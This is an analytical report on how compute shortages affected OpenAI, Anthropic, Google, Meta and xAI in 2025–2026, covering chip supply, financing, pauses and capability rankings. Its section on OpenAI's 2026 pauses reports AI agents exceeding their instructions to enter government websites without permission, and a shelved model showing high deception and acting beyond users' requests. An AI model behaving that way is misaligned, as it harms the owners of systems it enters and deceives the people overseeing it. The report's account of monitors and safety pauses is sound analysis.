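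So the shift to post-training was mainly a better use of chips, and OpenAI would probably have made it even with a much larger supply. It is less clear why the company did not go further, either by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 or by post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that either plan would have needed more time, data or compute for experiments than OpenAI had. During post-training a model attempts thousands of practice tasks, which someone has to design, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI also had reason to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

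If this is right, a chip shortage held GPT-5 back by limiting the experiments that came before the final run. More chips would have let OpenAI test post-training on larger models sooner. They would have helped less with designing tasks and collecting data, which also take people and time. Epoch AI is reasoning from outside the company and cannot say how much each limit mattered. It also mentions a simpler motive, that a smaller model costs less to run, but doubts this was very important because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used its answers to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation.

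A week after GPT-5 came out, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the inference capacity to offer them. If he was right, OpenAI's releases understate how fast its research was moving in 2025. But Altman risked little by saying this, since nobody outside the company could test the unreleased models.

### The pauses of 2026

A year later OpenAI delayed several projects for reasons that had little to do with chips. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might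 be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication, while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

On 20 September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again, this time stopping both training and evaluation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

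During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had found high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Beaumont adds that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

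Safety was probably not just an excuse for a slowdown caused by a chip shortage. OpenAI was very short of inference chips that September, and a new model would have attracted still more use. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the shortage alongside the talk of a safety slowdown. But to give safety as the reason, OpenAI had to admit that its agents had broken into places they shouldn't have been and that its model was deceptive. A company looking for an excuse would more likely have blamed the chip shortage, as OpenAI had done before. A lack of inference chips also would not explain why OpenAI stopped training.

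More chips would not bring forward a run that is on hold for safety reasons, however scarce compute is elsewhere in the company. The compute shortage was real, but the delayed models of 2026 are not evidence of it, because the shortage did not cause their delays.

The safeguards do use compute. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' actions during much of its training and testing, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors. At that rate, a team with 120 chips for such work can use only 100 of them for the task itself. The company also had to move many projects into more secure computing environments before they could resume, and it said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of that delay came from engineering, but the monitoring permanently adds to the compute that each experiment needs.

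### Lost sales and lost research

OpenAI has repeatedly had too few chips for its customers. The clearest case of this also hurting research came in March 2025, when OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that proved far more popular than expected. Altman said the company's GPUs were "melting", limited how many images people could make, and warned on 1 April that new releases would be late. Brockman later said that OpenAI had taken a large amount of compute away from research to keep the generator running, which he called sacrificing the future for the present.

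His account is good evidence that the shortage affected research, though how much it slowed progress is unknown. OpenAI released o3, its next major reasoning model, about three weeks after the image generator, but it must have done most of the work on o3 before it moved the chips. Losing the chips would have hurt experiments whose results were due months later.

In 2026 OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as its coding agent, Codex, reached four million weekly developers, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted Sora's chips for more valuable work. But even a company with plenty of chips would close a product that earned less than the rent on the chips it used, so the closure is evidence of a shortage only if Sora was covering that rent or was likely to.

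Demand for Codex kept rising. It had eight million users by July, two months earlier than OpenAI had forecast, according to 许's *OpenAI高管：Astra需求太猛，新的Pro订阅或被迫暂停*, published on a Chinese financial news site. IT之家's *GPT-6 Astra需求空前，OpenAI称必要时会暂停Pro新增订阅* (2026) reported about 20 million weekly users by early September. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but some paying customers could not use it because OpenAI lacked capacity. Altman called the launch a mess. Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex and ChatGPT, said he had never seen such demand, and within days OpenAI stopped selling new $200 Pro subscriptions.

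OpenAI may have lost little money by turning away people who wanted to pay $200 a month, which would make this weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears. The compute expert Lennart Heim told Scientific American that subscribers on flat fees often use more compute than their fee can buy. He also said that AI companies preferred limiting use to raising prices, so that everyone could try the product. A higher price would have shortened the queue without any more chips. OpenAI also got more use out of the chips it had. IT之家 reports that after some improvements, Astra used as little as a quarter to a third of its earlier share of a customer's allowance.

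The shortage came only weeks after OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. If the company had already set aside chips for that run, the delay should have freed a large number of them. OpenAI may have moved those chips to customers and still had too few, or it may have kept them for other research, which would mean it was protecting researchers' access to chips better than it had in 2025.

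OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise by about 80 per cent in 2025, the year of the image generator. Research compute therefore still grew over the year as a whole, but more slowly than OpenAI's researchers wanted because some chips went to customers. Those customers' payments may also have later made up for some of what Brockman described as a sacrifice. Anyone can look up the price of a lost subscription, but only OpenAI has seen what is probably the best record of the lost research, a ranked list of 300 projects that shows what its managers would have done with more chips.

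## Anthropic in 2026: money available, computing capacity short

By late October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would have paid for more than three years of compute at the rate it was then spending. Yet its customers kept running into limits. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The technology analyst Nick Patience, who reported the survey, gives figures of 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits would exist even with plentiful chips, but that is true of all three products, so the gap suggests that Anthropic was shorter of compute than its rivals. (Claude's customers may also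 simply have used it for heavier work.)

### Ordering compute before the demand is known

In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how a company can have money but too little compute. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a lab has to decide in early 2026 how much compute it will want in 2027. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save it from bankruptcy. He said the same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or reached the expected level a year late.

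Ordering too little compute is much less dangerous than ordering too much. The lab has to turn some customers away, and they may go to a competitor, but it survives. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute whether or not it has customers, while the customers can leave whenever they like. These contract terms widen the difference in risk. Amodei therefore ordered enough for strong growth, but not for another year of tenfold growth. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), he has signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much.

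Both money and chip supply limited how much compute Anthropic could order. If compute takes one to two years to arrive, Anthropic had to reserve its capacity for the spring of 2026 in 2024 or early 2025. At the growth rate Amodei described, its revenue was then about $1 billion a year or less. Its compute for the second quarter of 2026 alone cost $5.6 billion. Anthropic had plenty of money when the shortage came, but it was a much smaller company when it could still have prevented it. Cheaper compute would have let it order more at the same risk, but supply was also limited. When asked why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute, Amodei first replied that the world could not produce that much.

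Amodei also described how a wrong forecast of demand affects research. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for research and half to serve customers. The customers pay it $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. On those numbers, if demand is a third higher than forecast, serving customers takes about $67 billion of the compute, which leaves $33 billion for research, and profit doubles to $100 billion. If demand is a third lower, research gets $67 billion and the lab only breaks even. A lab that orders too little compute can therefore report high profits while its research runs short of compute.

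A lab can refuse customers and keep its chips for research, and Anthropic's usage limits show that it did refuse some customers. This account is therefore too simple in treating demand as what decides how the lab splits its chips.

### From usage limits to SpaceX

Anthropic's growth exceeded its forecast in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei told a developer conference in May that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year "and yet we saw 80x" (VentureBeat). He called this "the reason we have had difficulties with compute" (Fortune, 2026). The 80x figure is an annualised rate, which means that revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied them by about 1.8, so by the end of March demand was nearly 70 per cent above the plan.

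The surprise came mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Cowork, a similar agent for office work, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. By early April, paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Anthropic lowered their limits at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. OpenAI responded by announcing it would double its own limits.

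In May Anthropic turned to SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI, for compute. By October it had signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a reading of the amended prospectus, put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The figures are consistent, because $3.1 billion a month from October 2026 to the end of 2029 comes to about $121 billion. But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

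Anthropic said in the amended prospectus that its third-quarter compute included $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. It did not name the seller, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

These purchases made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter, which rose 77 per cent to $9.9 billion. Its long-term contracts alone would have cost $4.9 billion, less than its total compute bill for the previous quarter. Revenue grew by 47 per cent, more slowly than the compute bill, so Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

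This is some of the best evidence of a compute shortage at any lab. Anthropic reported it in a securities filing, where false statements carry legal penalties, and it made the company's results look worse. A company that could get enough compute at the long-term price would not buy half its supply at a much higher one. Part of the premium was for flexibility, however, because a contract that the buyer can soon cancel is worth more than one that runs for years, particularly to a company that fears ordering too much.

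### Suppliers that are also rivals

In October, The Wall Street Journal reported from a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the company was having trouble getting enough computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to a summary by Сизов (2026), *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, these companies increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor rather than a customer. Anthropic released the public version of the prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

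Anthropic's published warnings are more cautious than the newspaper's account. It told investors that developing and running frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It also said that its cloud suppliers, which need compute for their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. A prospectus lists things that might happen, so this passage does not establish that any supplier had held back chips. It does show that Anthropic considered research and service to customers equally exposed, since both depend on the same supply.

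The suppliers would also lose by withholding compute from Anthropic. In 2025, 47 per cent of its sales went through Amazon's and Google's platforms, according to *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* (張, 2026). Both companies own large stakes in Anthropic, and Google announced in April that it planned to invest up to $40 billion more. Each had also contracted to supply it with more than $100 billion of compute. It seems more likely that they were short of chips themselves and served their own products first, as cloud companies had done in 2023. SpaceX, which also competes with Anthropic, sold it a great deal of compute at a high price.

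Anthropic is now trying to rely less on these companies through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips in data centres that other firms build and manage for it. It reserves the buildings and power early, because they take longest, and puts off committing to the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", so it doesn't have to forecast its demand for them as far ahead. It can then replace its expensive short-term compute with the new capacity. But Сизов reports that Anthropic was worried about the limited track record of the firms running these data centres.

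### Whether the whole world was short

Anthropic could be short of compute even if the world had enough, because other companies might hold the contracts for it. Epoch AI tried to gauge the world's capacity by estimating how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI processing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them were running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download.

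They calculated separately how long the chips take to read a request and to write the reply. Reading is mostly limited by processing speed, because the model can handle all the tokens of a request at once. Writing is mostly limited by how fast the chips can move data from memory, because the model produces one token at a time and has to look back at everything before it. The researchers then corrected their formulas using 111 measured runs of a closely related model. For replies of 1,000 tokens, their estimates of the total output were:

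| Length of request (tokens) | Output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

At the time, all AI providers were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, including input tokens. Epoch AI concluded that there was enough capacity for this, at least if requests were short or medium in length. Agents that work through large amounts of code send much longer requests. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could not supply most of that range at the longest request length. This helps explain why the shortage hit Anthropic so hard, since coding agents were behind much of its growth.

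Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4× a year and demand about 10×, which would roughly triple the ratio of demand to capacity every year. For requests of 25,000 tokens, demand from engineers at the top of the range would overtake the capacity of these chips in about five months, and demand from those at the bottom would do so in about three years.

The growth rate for demand is the less reliable of the two because it comes from the total number of tokens that Google and other providers process, which does not distinguish large models from small ones. If much of the growth came from small models, it would need far less compute than the number of tokens implies. More efficient models could also let the same chips do more useful work. The estimate is therefore better evidence of a shortage for large models doing long tasks than of a shortage for AI in general. In early 2026 Anthropic's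 main problem was probably that other companies had reserved the chips it needed. As demand catches up with the world's capacity, Anthropic will find it harder to solve that problem by renting from a rival.

### Capital as the bottleneck

In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in infrastructure. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion that investors lent for this expansion, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The expansion is therefore a good test of whether investors will lend to a lab based on expected growth.

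The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chips serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, also promises to cover most of any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75 per cent interest on most of that portion and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. The support explains only part of the difference, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

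Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying its rent.

Anthropic could therefore borrow on reasonable terms, but it could not get compute quickly. The lenders release the money for the TPUs in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and expect to have paid out only about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. A deal from early 2026 could do little for customers facing limits that April. But the study covers a single, unusually successful company. Much of the debt relied on the credit of Google and Broadcom, and a weaker lab might not have found such backers.

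*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, argues the opposite. It reports a discussion among executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out AI chips. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Lenders worry that the chips will lose their value within about six years and that too much of the demand comes from a few large customers. The executives want cheaper loans, so they have an interest in persuading lenders that these worries are mistaken.

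Two of them also gave reasons to doubt the title. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always pay for construction to fulfil contracts with creditworthy customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda said the mismatch between slow construction and fast-growing demand could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", which is close to Amodei's explanation.

Capital did become a bigger problem for such suppliers in the autumn. By November, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding about 15 per cent, according to Patience. Lambda had missed a deadline to secure a data centre lease, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel a $34.9 billion contract. Another supplier, Nscale, had not yet found the financing that up to $44.6 billion of its business with Anthropic depended on.

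These problems threaten Anthropic's future supply more than they explain its shortage in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the company's $895.4 billion in commitments was conditional or could be terminated, but that only $4.3 billion of this would fall due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic added a warning to its amended prospectus that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lose their financing. A lab with plenty of cash can therefore still run short of compute because its suppliers cannot borrow. Anthropic could pay them earlier or lend to them, but it would then take on more of the risk that Amodei had tried to avoid.

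### Whether research lost chips to customers

Anthropic's models stayed at or near the top of the field through 2026, so the shortage did not cripple its research, though it may have slowed it. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have said publicly that the company took chips from research to serve customers, as Brockman has said of OpenAI, and the other evidence of a slowdown is circumstantial.

Axios reported in April, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce its costs. This suggests that customers had priority over training on some chips during the day, though a sensible company would also schedule training this way to use chips that would otherwise sit idle at night. Pausing a training run at busy times makes it take longer on the same chips, although using spare capacity at night could make up for some of the delay.

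Anthropic's accounts fit Amodei's description of a lab that had ordered too little compute. It made an operating profit in the second quarter, just after demand had exceeded its plan, and in his model such a profit comes partly from doing less research. But he said that his numbers were not Anthropic's, and a company can make a profit for other reasons, such as higher prices or more efficient models. The loss in the third quarter does not show that research recovered, because Anthropic was then paying much more for some of its compute.

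Even if research received a smaller share of Anthropic's compute, it probably received more compute than before, because the company's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If research's share had fallen from a half to a third in a year when total spending quadrupled, spending on research compute would still have grown about 2.7-fold. It might have grown fourfold if the share had stayed the same.

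Amodei gave a reason to think such a loss would be modest. He argued that the benefits of research compute grow only with its logarithm, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. In his example, raising research's share of a $100 billion budget from 50 to 70 per cent would provide only 1.4 times as much compute. The lab might benefit more from spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. This is a good argument against giving research nearly all the chips, but it is less reassuring about a sudden cut, because the same logarithmic relationship means that each dollar matters more as the research budget shrinks.

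One possible sign of damage was that Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a "rough patch" in how useful Anthropic's models were compared with competitors'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If Anthropic had moved chips away from research in the spring, that might have led to weaker models in the summer. But Mowshowitz does not blame a lack of chips, and he mentions other causes, including customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data. The shortage could also have slowed revenue growth directly by limiting how much compute Anthropic could sell.

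### The delay of the next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for slower AI development, explains that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was "primarily" to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay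 if necessary.

Amodei did not mention a shortage of compute, and he had little reason to hide one. He had openly blamed a shortage in May, and Anthropic had since described the problem at length to investors. A false explanation would also have been risky for a company that had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier.

Other changes at Anthropic support the stated reasons, since none of them would make sense as a response to a lack of chips. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its systems for detecting misuse. It was moving more than 100 additional staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards work. It had also begun waiting 14 days after training any model that advances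 the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

The delay's effect on Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and be turning to post-training anyway, in which case it would lose little. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing Anthropic's original schedule. The delay may even have eased the shortage, since any chips Anthropic had reserved for pretraining in November and December could serve customers or run other experiments until January.

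## Google, Meta and xAI: labs with ample compute and uneven results

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute and have often run short of it. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI belong to companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips. If compute limits progress, labs with more compute should usually have better models, whether they rent or own it.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute, in H100-equivalents, and the score of the lab's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

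| Lab | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 (90 per cent range) | Best ECI score, end of 2025 | Best ECI score, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 149.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) |
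| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 154.6 (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 147.1 (Grok 4) | 148.9 (Grok 4.3) |

The five labs rank in nearly the same order by compute and by capability. At the end of 2025, the only difference was that xAI had a better model than Meta with less compute. By mid-2026, Meta had overtaken xAI in capability, and the only mismatch was that Anthropic had passed Google. A random ordering of five labs would match at least this closely about once in 24 tries.

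The match is weaker if compute takes time to turn into models. Labs did much of the work on their 2025 models with the chips they had at the start of that year. Meta had the third-largest stock then, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), yet it finished the year last. A random ordering would match that well about one time in six.

Other model rankings match the labs' compute less closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 xAI ranked second, ahead of Google and OpenAI, although only 22 points separated first place from fourth. With that gap, the leader would win about 53 per cent of votes against the fourth-placed model. In July Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, listed six labs with a model scoring at least 51 on its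 index. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, but not Google. By November the match was closer again. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the top three models came from the three labs with the most compute a year earlier.

Rankings ignore how large the gaps are. One way to compare the gaps is to convert them into time. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so a lab with 1/4.5 of its compute is a year behind. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lab 14 points behind is also a year behind. On that basis, the other labs trailed OpenAI by roughly this many months:

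| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 | Capability, end of 2025 | Capability, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| xAI | 8 | 7 | 11 |

The estimates are too rough for the close agreement in some rows to mean much. But errors in the compute estimates can't explain Meta's 19-month gap. Even if Meta's compute was at the bottom of its estimated range and OpenAI's was at the top, Meta would have been only about 10 months behind in compute.

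### Meta: plenty of chips and a weak model

At the end of 2025 Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. About 1.7 million of these were probably in operation. Epoch AI thinks Meta's AI lab had about half of them, though its share could have been anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Most of the rest ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users.

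Meta also had many chips in one place. In 2024 it used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest known training runs at the time. By the end of that year it had built a cluster of 100,000 chips for its next frontier models.

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models in April 2025. The better of the two, Maverick, scored 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 11 days earlier. That gap represents about ten months of progress. Meta had advertised Maverick's high rank on the Arena leaderboard, but it had entered an experimental version that differed from the one it released. The released version disappointed many developers.

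Maverick was a fairly small model, and its final training run used about a seventeenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. Meta put far more compute into Behemoth, the largest model in the family, which it trained on 32,000 H100s. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and Meta never released it. The run used only about a third of the chips in the new cluster. Meta may have needed the rest for experiments, but it evidently could have given Behemoth more chips if its engineers had thought that would save the model.

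Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by recruiting researchers from rival labs and spending $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. He put the new hires in the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised them "by far the greatest compute per researcher". In April 2026 the lab released Muse Spark, which scored 21.5 points more than Maverick had a year earlier and was about three points behind the best model then available. By September an improved version, Muse Spark 1.3, was ahead of every Google model on Artificial Analysis's index.

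Meta's recovery probably owed more to its new staff and methods than to extra chips. Its lab's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, but OpenAI's grew slightly faster, so Meta's fell from 64 to 57 per cent of OpenAI's. However, Epoch AI's range for Meta at the end of 2024 runs from 124,000 to 480,000, so its relative compute may have risen. The new researchers would also have achieved much less without Meta's large supply of chips, which had helped attract them.

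### xAI: a fast start, then chips for rent

xAI is the best example of compute helping a newcomer to catch up. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from the cloud company Oracle. In September 2024 it finished the first phase of Colossus, a data centre near Memphis, with 100,000 chips. By February 2025 it had about 200,000 there.

xAI's models improved quickly as the chips arrived. In December 2024, the latest version of Grok 2 was 12 points behind OpenAI's o1. Grok 3, trained with about 12 times as much compute as Grok 2, came out two months later and was less than four points behind. In July 2025, Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier.

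xAI needed a great deal of compute to get there. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4's final training run used more than seven times as much as GPT-5's, yet GPT-5 scored three points higher a month later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. A young lab may have made up for weaker methods by using more chips, which a lab with fewer could not have done. But OpenAI had also spent heavily on experiments before it trained GPT-5, so a comparison of final runs exaggerates the difference in efficiency.

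xAI fell behind other labs even as it added chips. Its total compute tripled during 2025, but Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, scored less than two points higher than Grok 4 on Artificial Analysis's index. Grok 4.5 did better in July, beating Meta's best model. By then SpaceX had bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and Cursor's staff began developing models with xAI's staff.

In May 2026 SpaceX began leasing much of its capacity to Anthropic, including all of the original Colossus. This left xAI with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, still well above its total at the end of 2025. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month, starting in October.

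Google's rent to SpaceX, xAI's owner, works out at about $11 per chip per hour. The chips are presumably from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which companies could rent for $3.30 to $4 an hour under long contracts in August 2025. A lab desperate for compute would not normally let its owner rent chips to competitors, but at this price the lease suggests only that SpaceX's managers expected each chip to be worth less than $11 an hour to their own researchers. It does not show that the chips were idle, and they might well have been worth more to xAI than the usual rent.

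### Google: its own chips, and still too few

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Three-quarters of that compute came from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs cost Google less than half as much as a lab pays to rent Nvidia chips with the same processing power from a cloud company.

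But Google has many uses for its chips. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Google Cloud uses its share to serve outside customers, including Anthropic, but also to run Gemini models for businesses. Google's other products share the rest with DeepMind. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind accounted for 46 per cent of Google's operating chips, counting both research and running its models.

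Alphabet's executives have complained of shortages for two years. Ashkenazi told analysts in February 2025 that Google Cloud had ended 2024 with more demand than it could serve, and in July that she expected supply to remain tight into 2026. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said "We are supply-constrained" in an interview on the Cheeky Pint podcast, reported by PPC Land, and named memory chips as one of the main limits. The podcast's page for the interview, *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*, calls 2026 the year of the supply crunch. By then Pichai was spending an hour a week allocating TPUs among projects and teams.

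In October Pichai said that Google allocates compute to DeepMind's research and frontier models first, then plans for its other businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said this meant "forgoing short-term revenues" at Google Cloud, and that a new customer would find it extremely hard to get capacity for 2027. He also said that current supply reflected decisions he had made in 2024, and that the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much.

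Pichai's account is more credible than a general complaint about shortages because he admitted that cloud customers come last, which they would not have liked to hear. He did not say how much revenue Google had given up. The price of the SpaceX lease is firmer evidence of a shortage. Although Google owned more chips than anyone, it agreed to pay about three times the previous year's usual rent for chips in a rival's data centre.

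Google was short of compute as a company, but its researchers should have been the last people there to feel the shortage, and they still fell behind. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in February 2026, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its lead at four points. Pichai promised a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but it had still not appeared by early September, when Google's best model was in tenth place.

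During the same months Google released four versions of Flash, its smaller and cheaper model. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites people who told The Wall Street Journal that Flash takes less compute to modify, so several teams could test different ideas on it at once. Changes to the larger Pro models needed more resources, and work on Pro stalled while Flash went ahead. This is close to the test that Rodrik's work suggests, which is whether projects that depend heavily on a scarce input stall while others continue.

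The pattern has other explanations. Shao also reports that Google discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, which suggests a problem with methods as well as chips. Flash also suited Google commercially, because a model that takes less compute to run lets it serve more customers with limited capacity. Google had also been behind in coding, and by April it had set up a special team to catch up, with its co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved.

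Google recovered too quickly for a growing supply of chips to be the main reason. In late October Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, first. Google had been tenth about eight weeks earlier. Its compute cannot have grown much relative to its rivals' in that time, and the chips from SpaceX would have arrived too late to train the model. More likely, Google finished work it had begun months earlier. Its rank in either September or October alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how much its compute helped.

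### What a comparison of labs can miss

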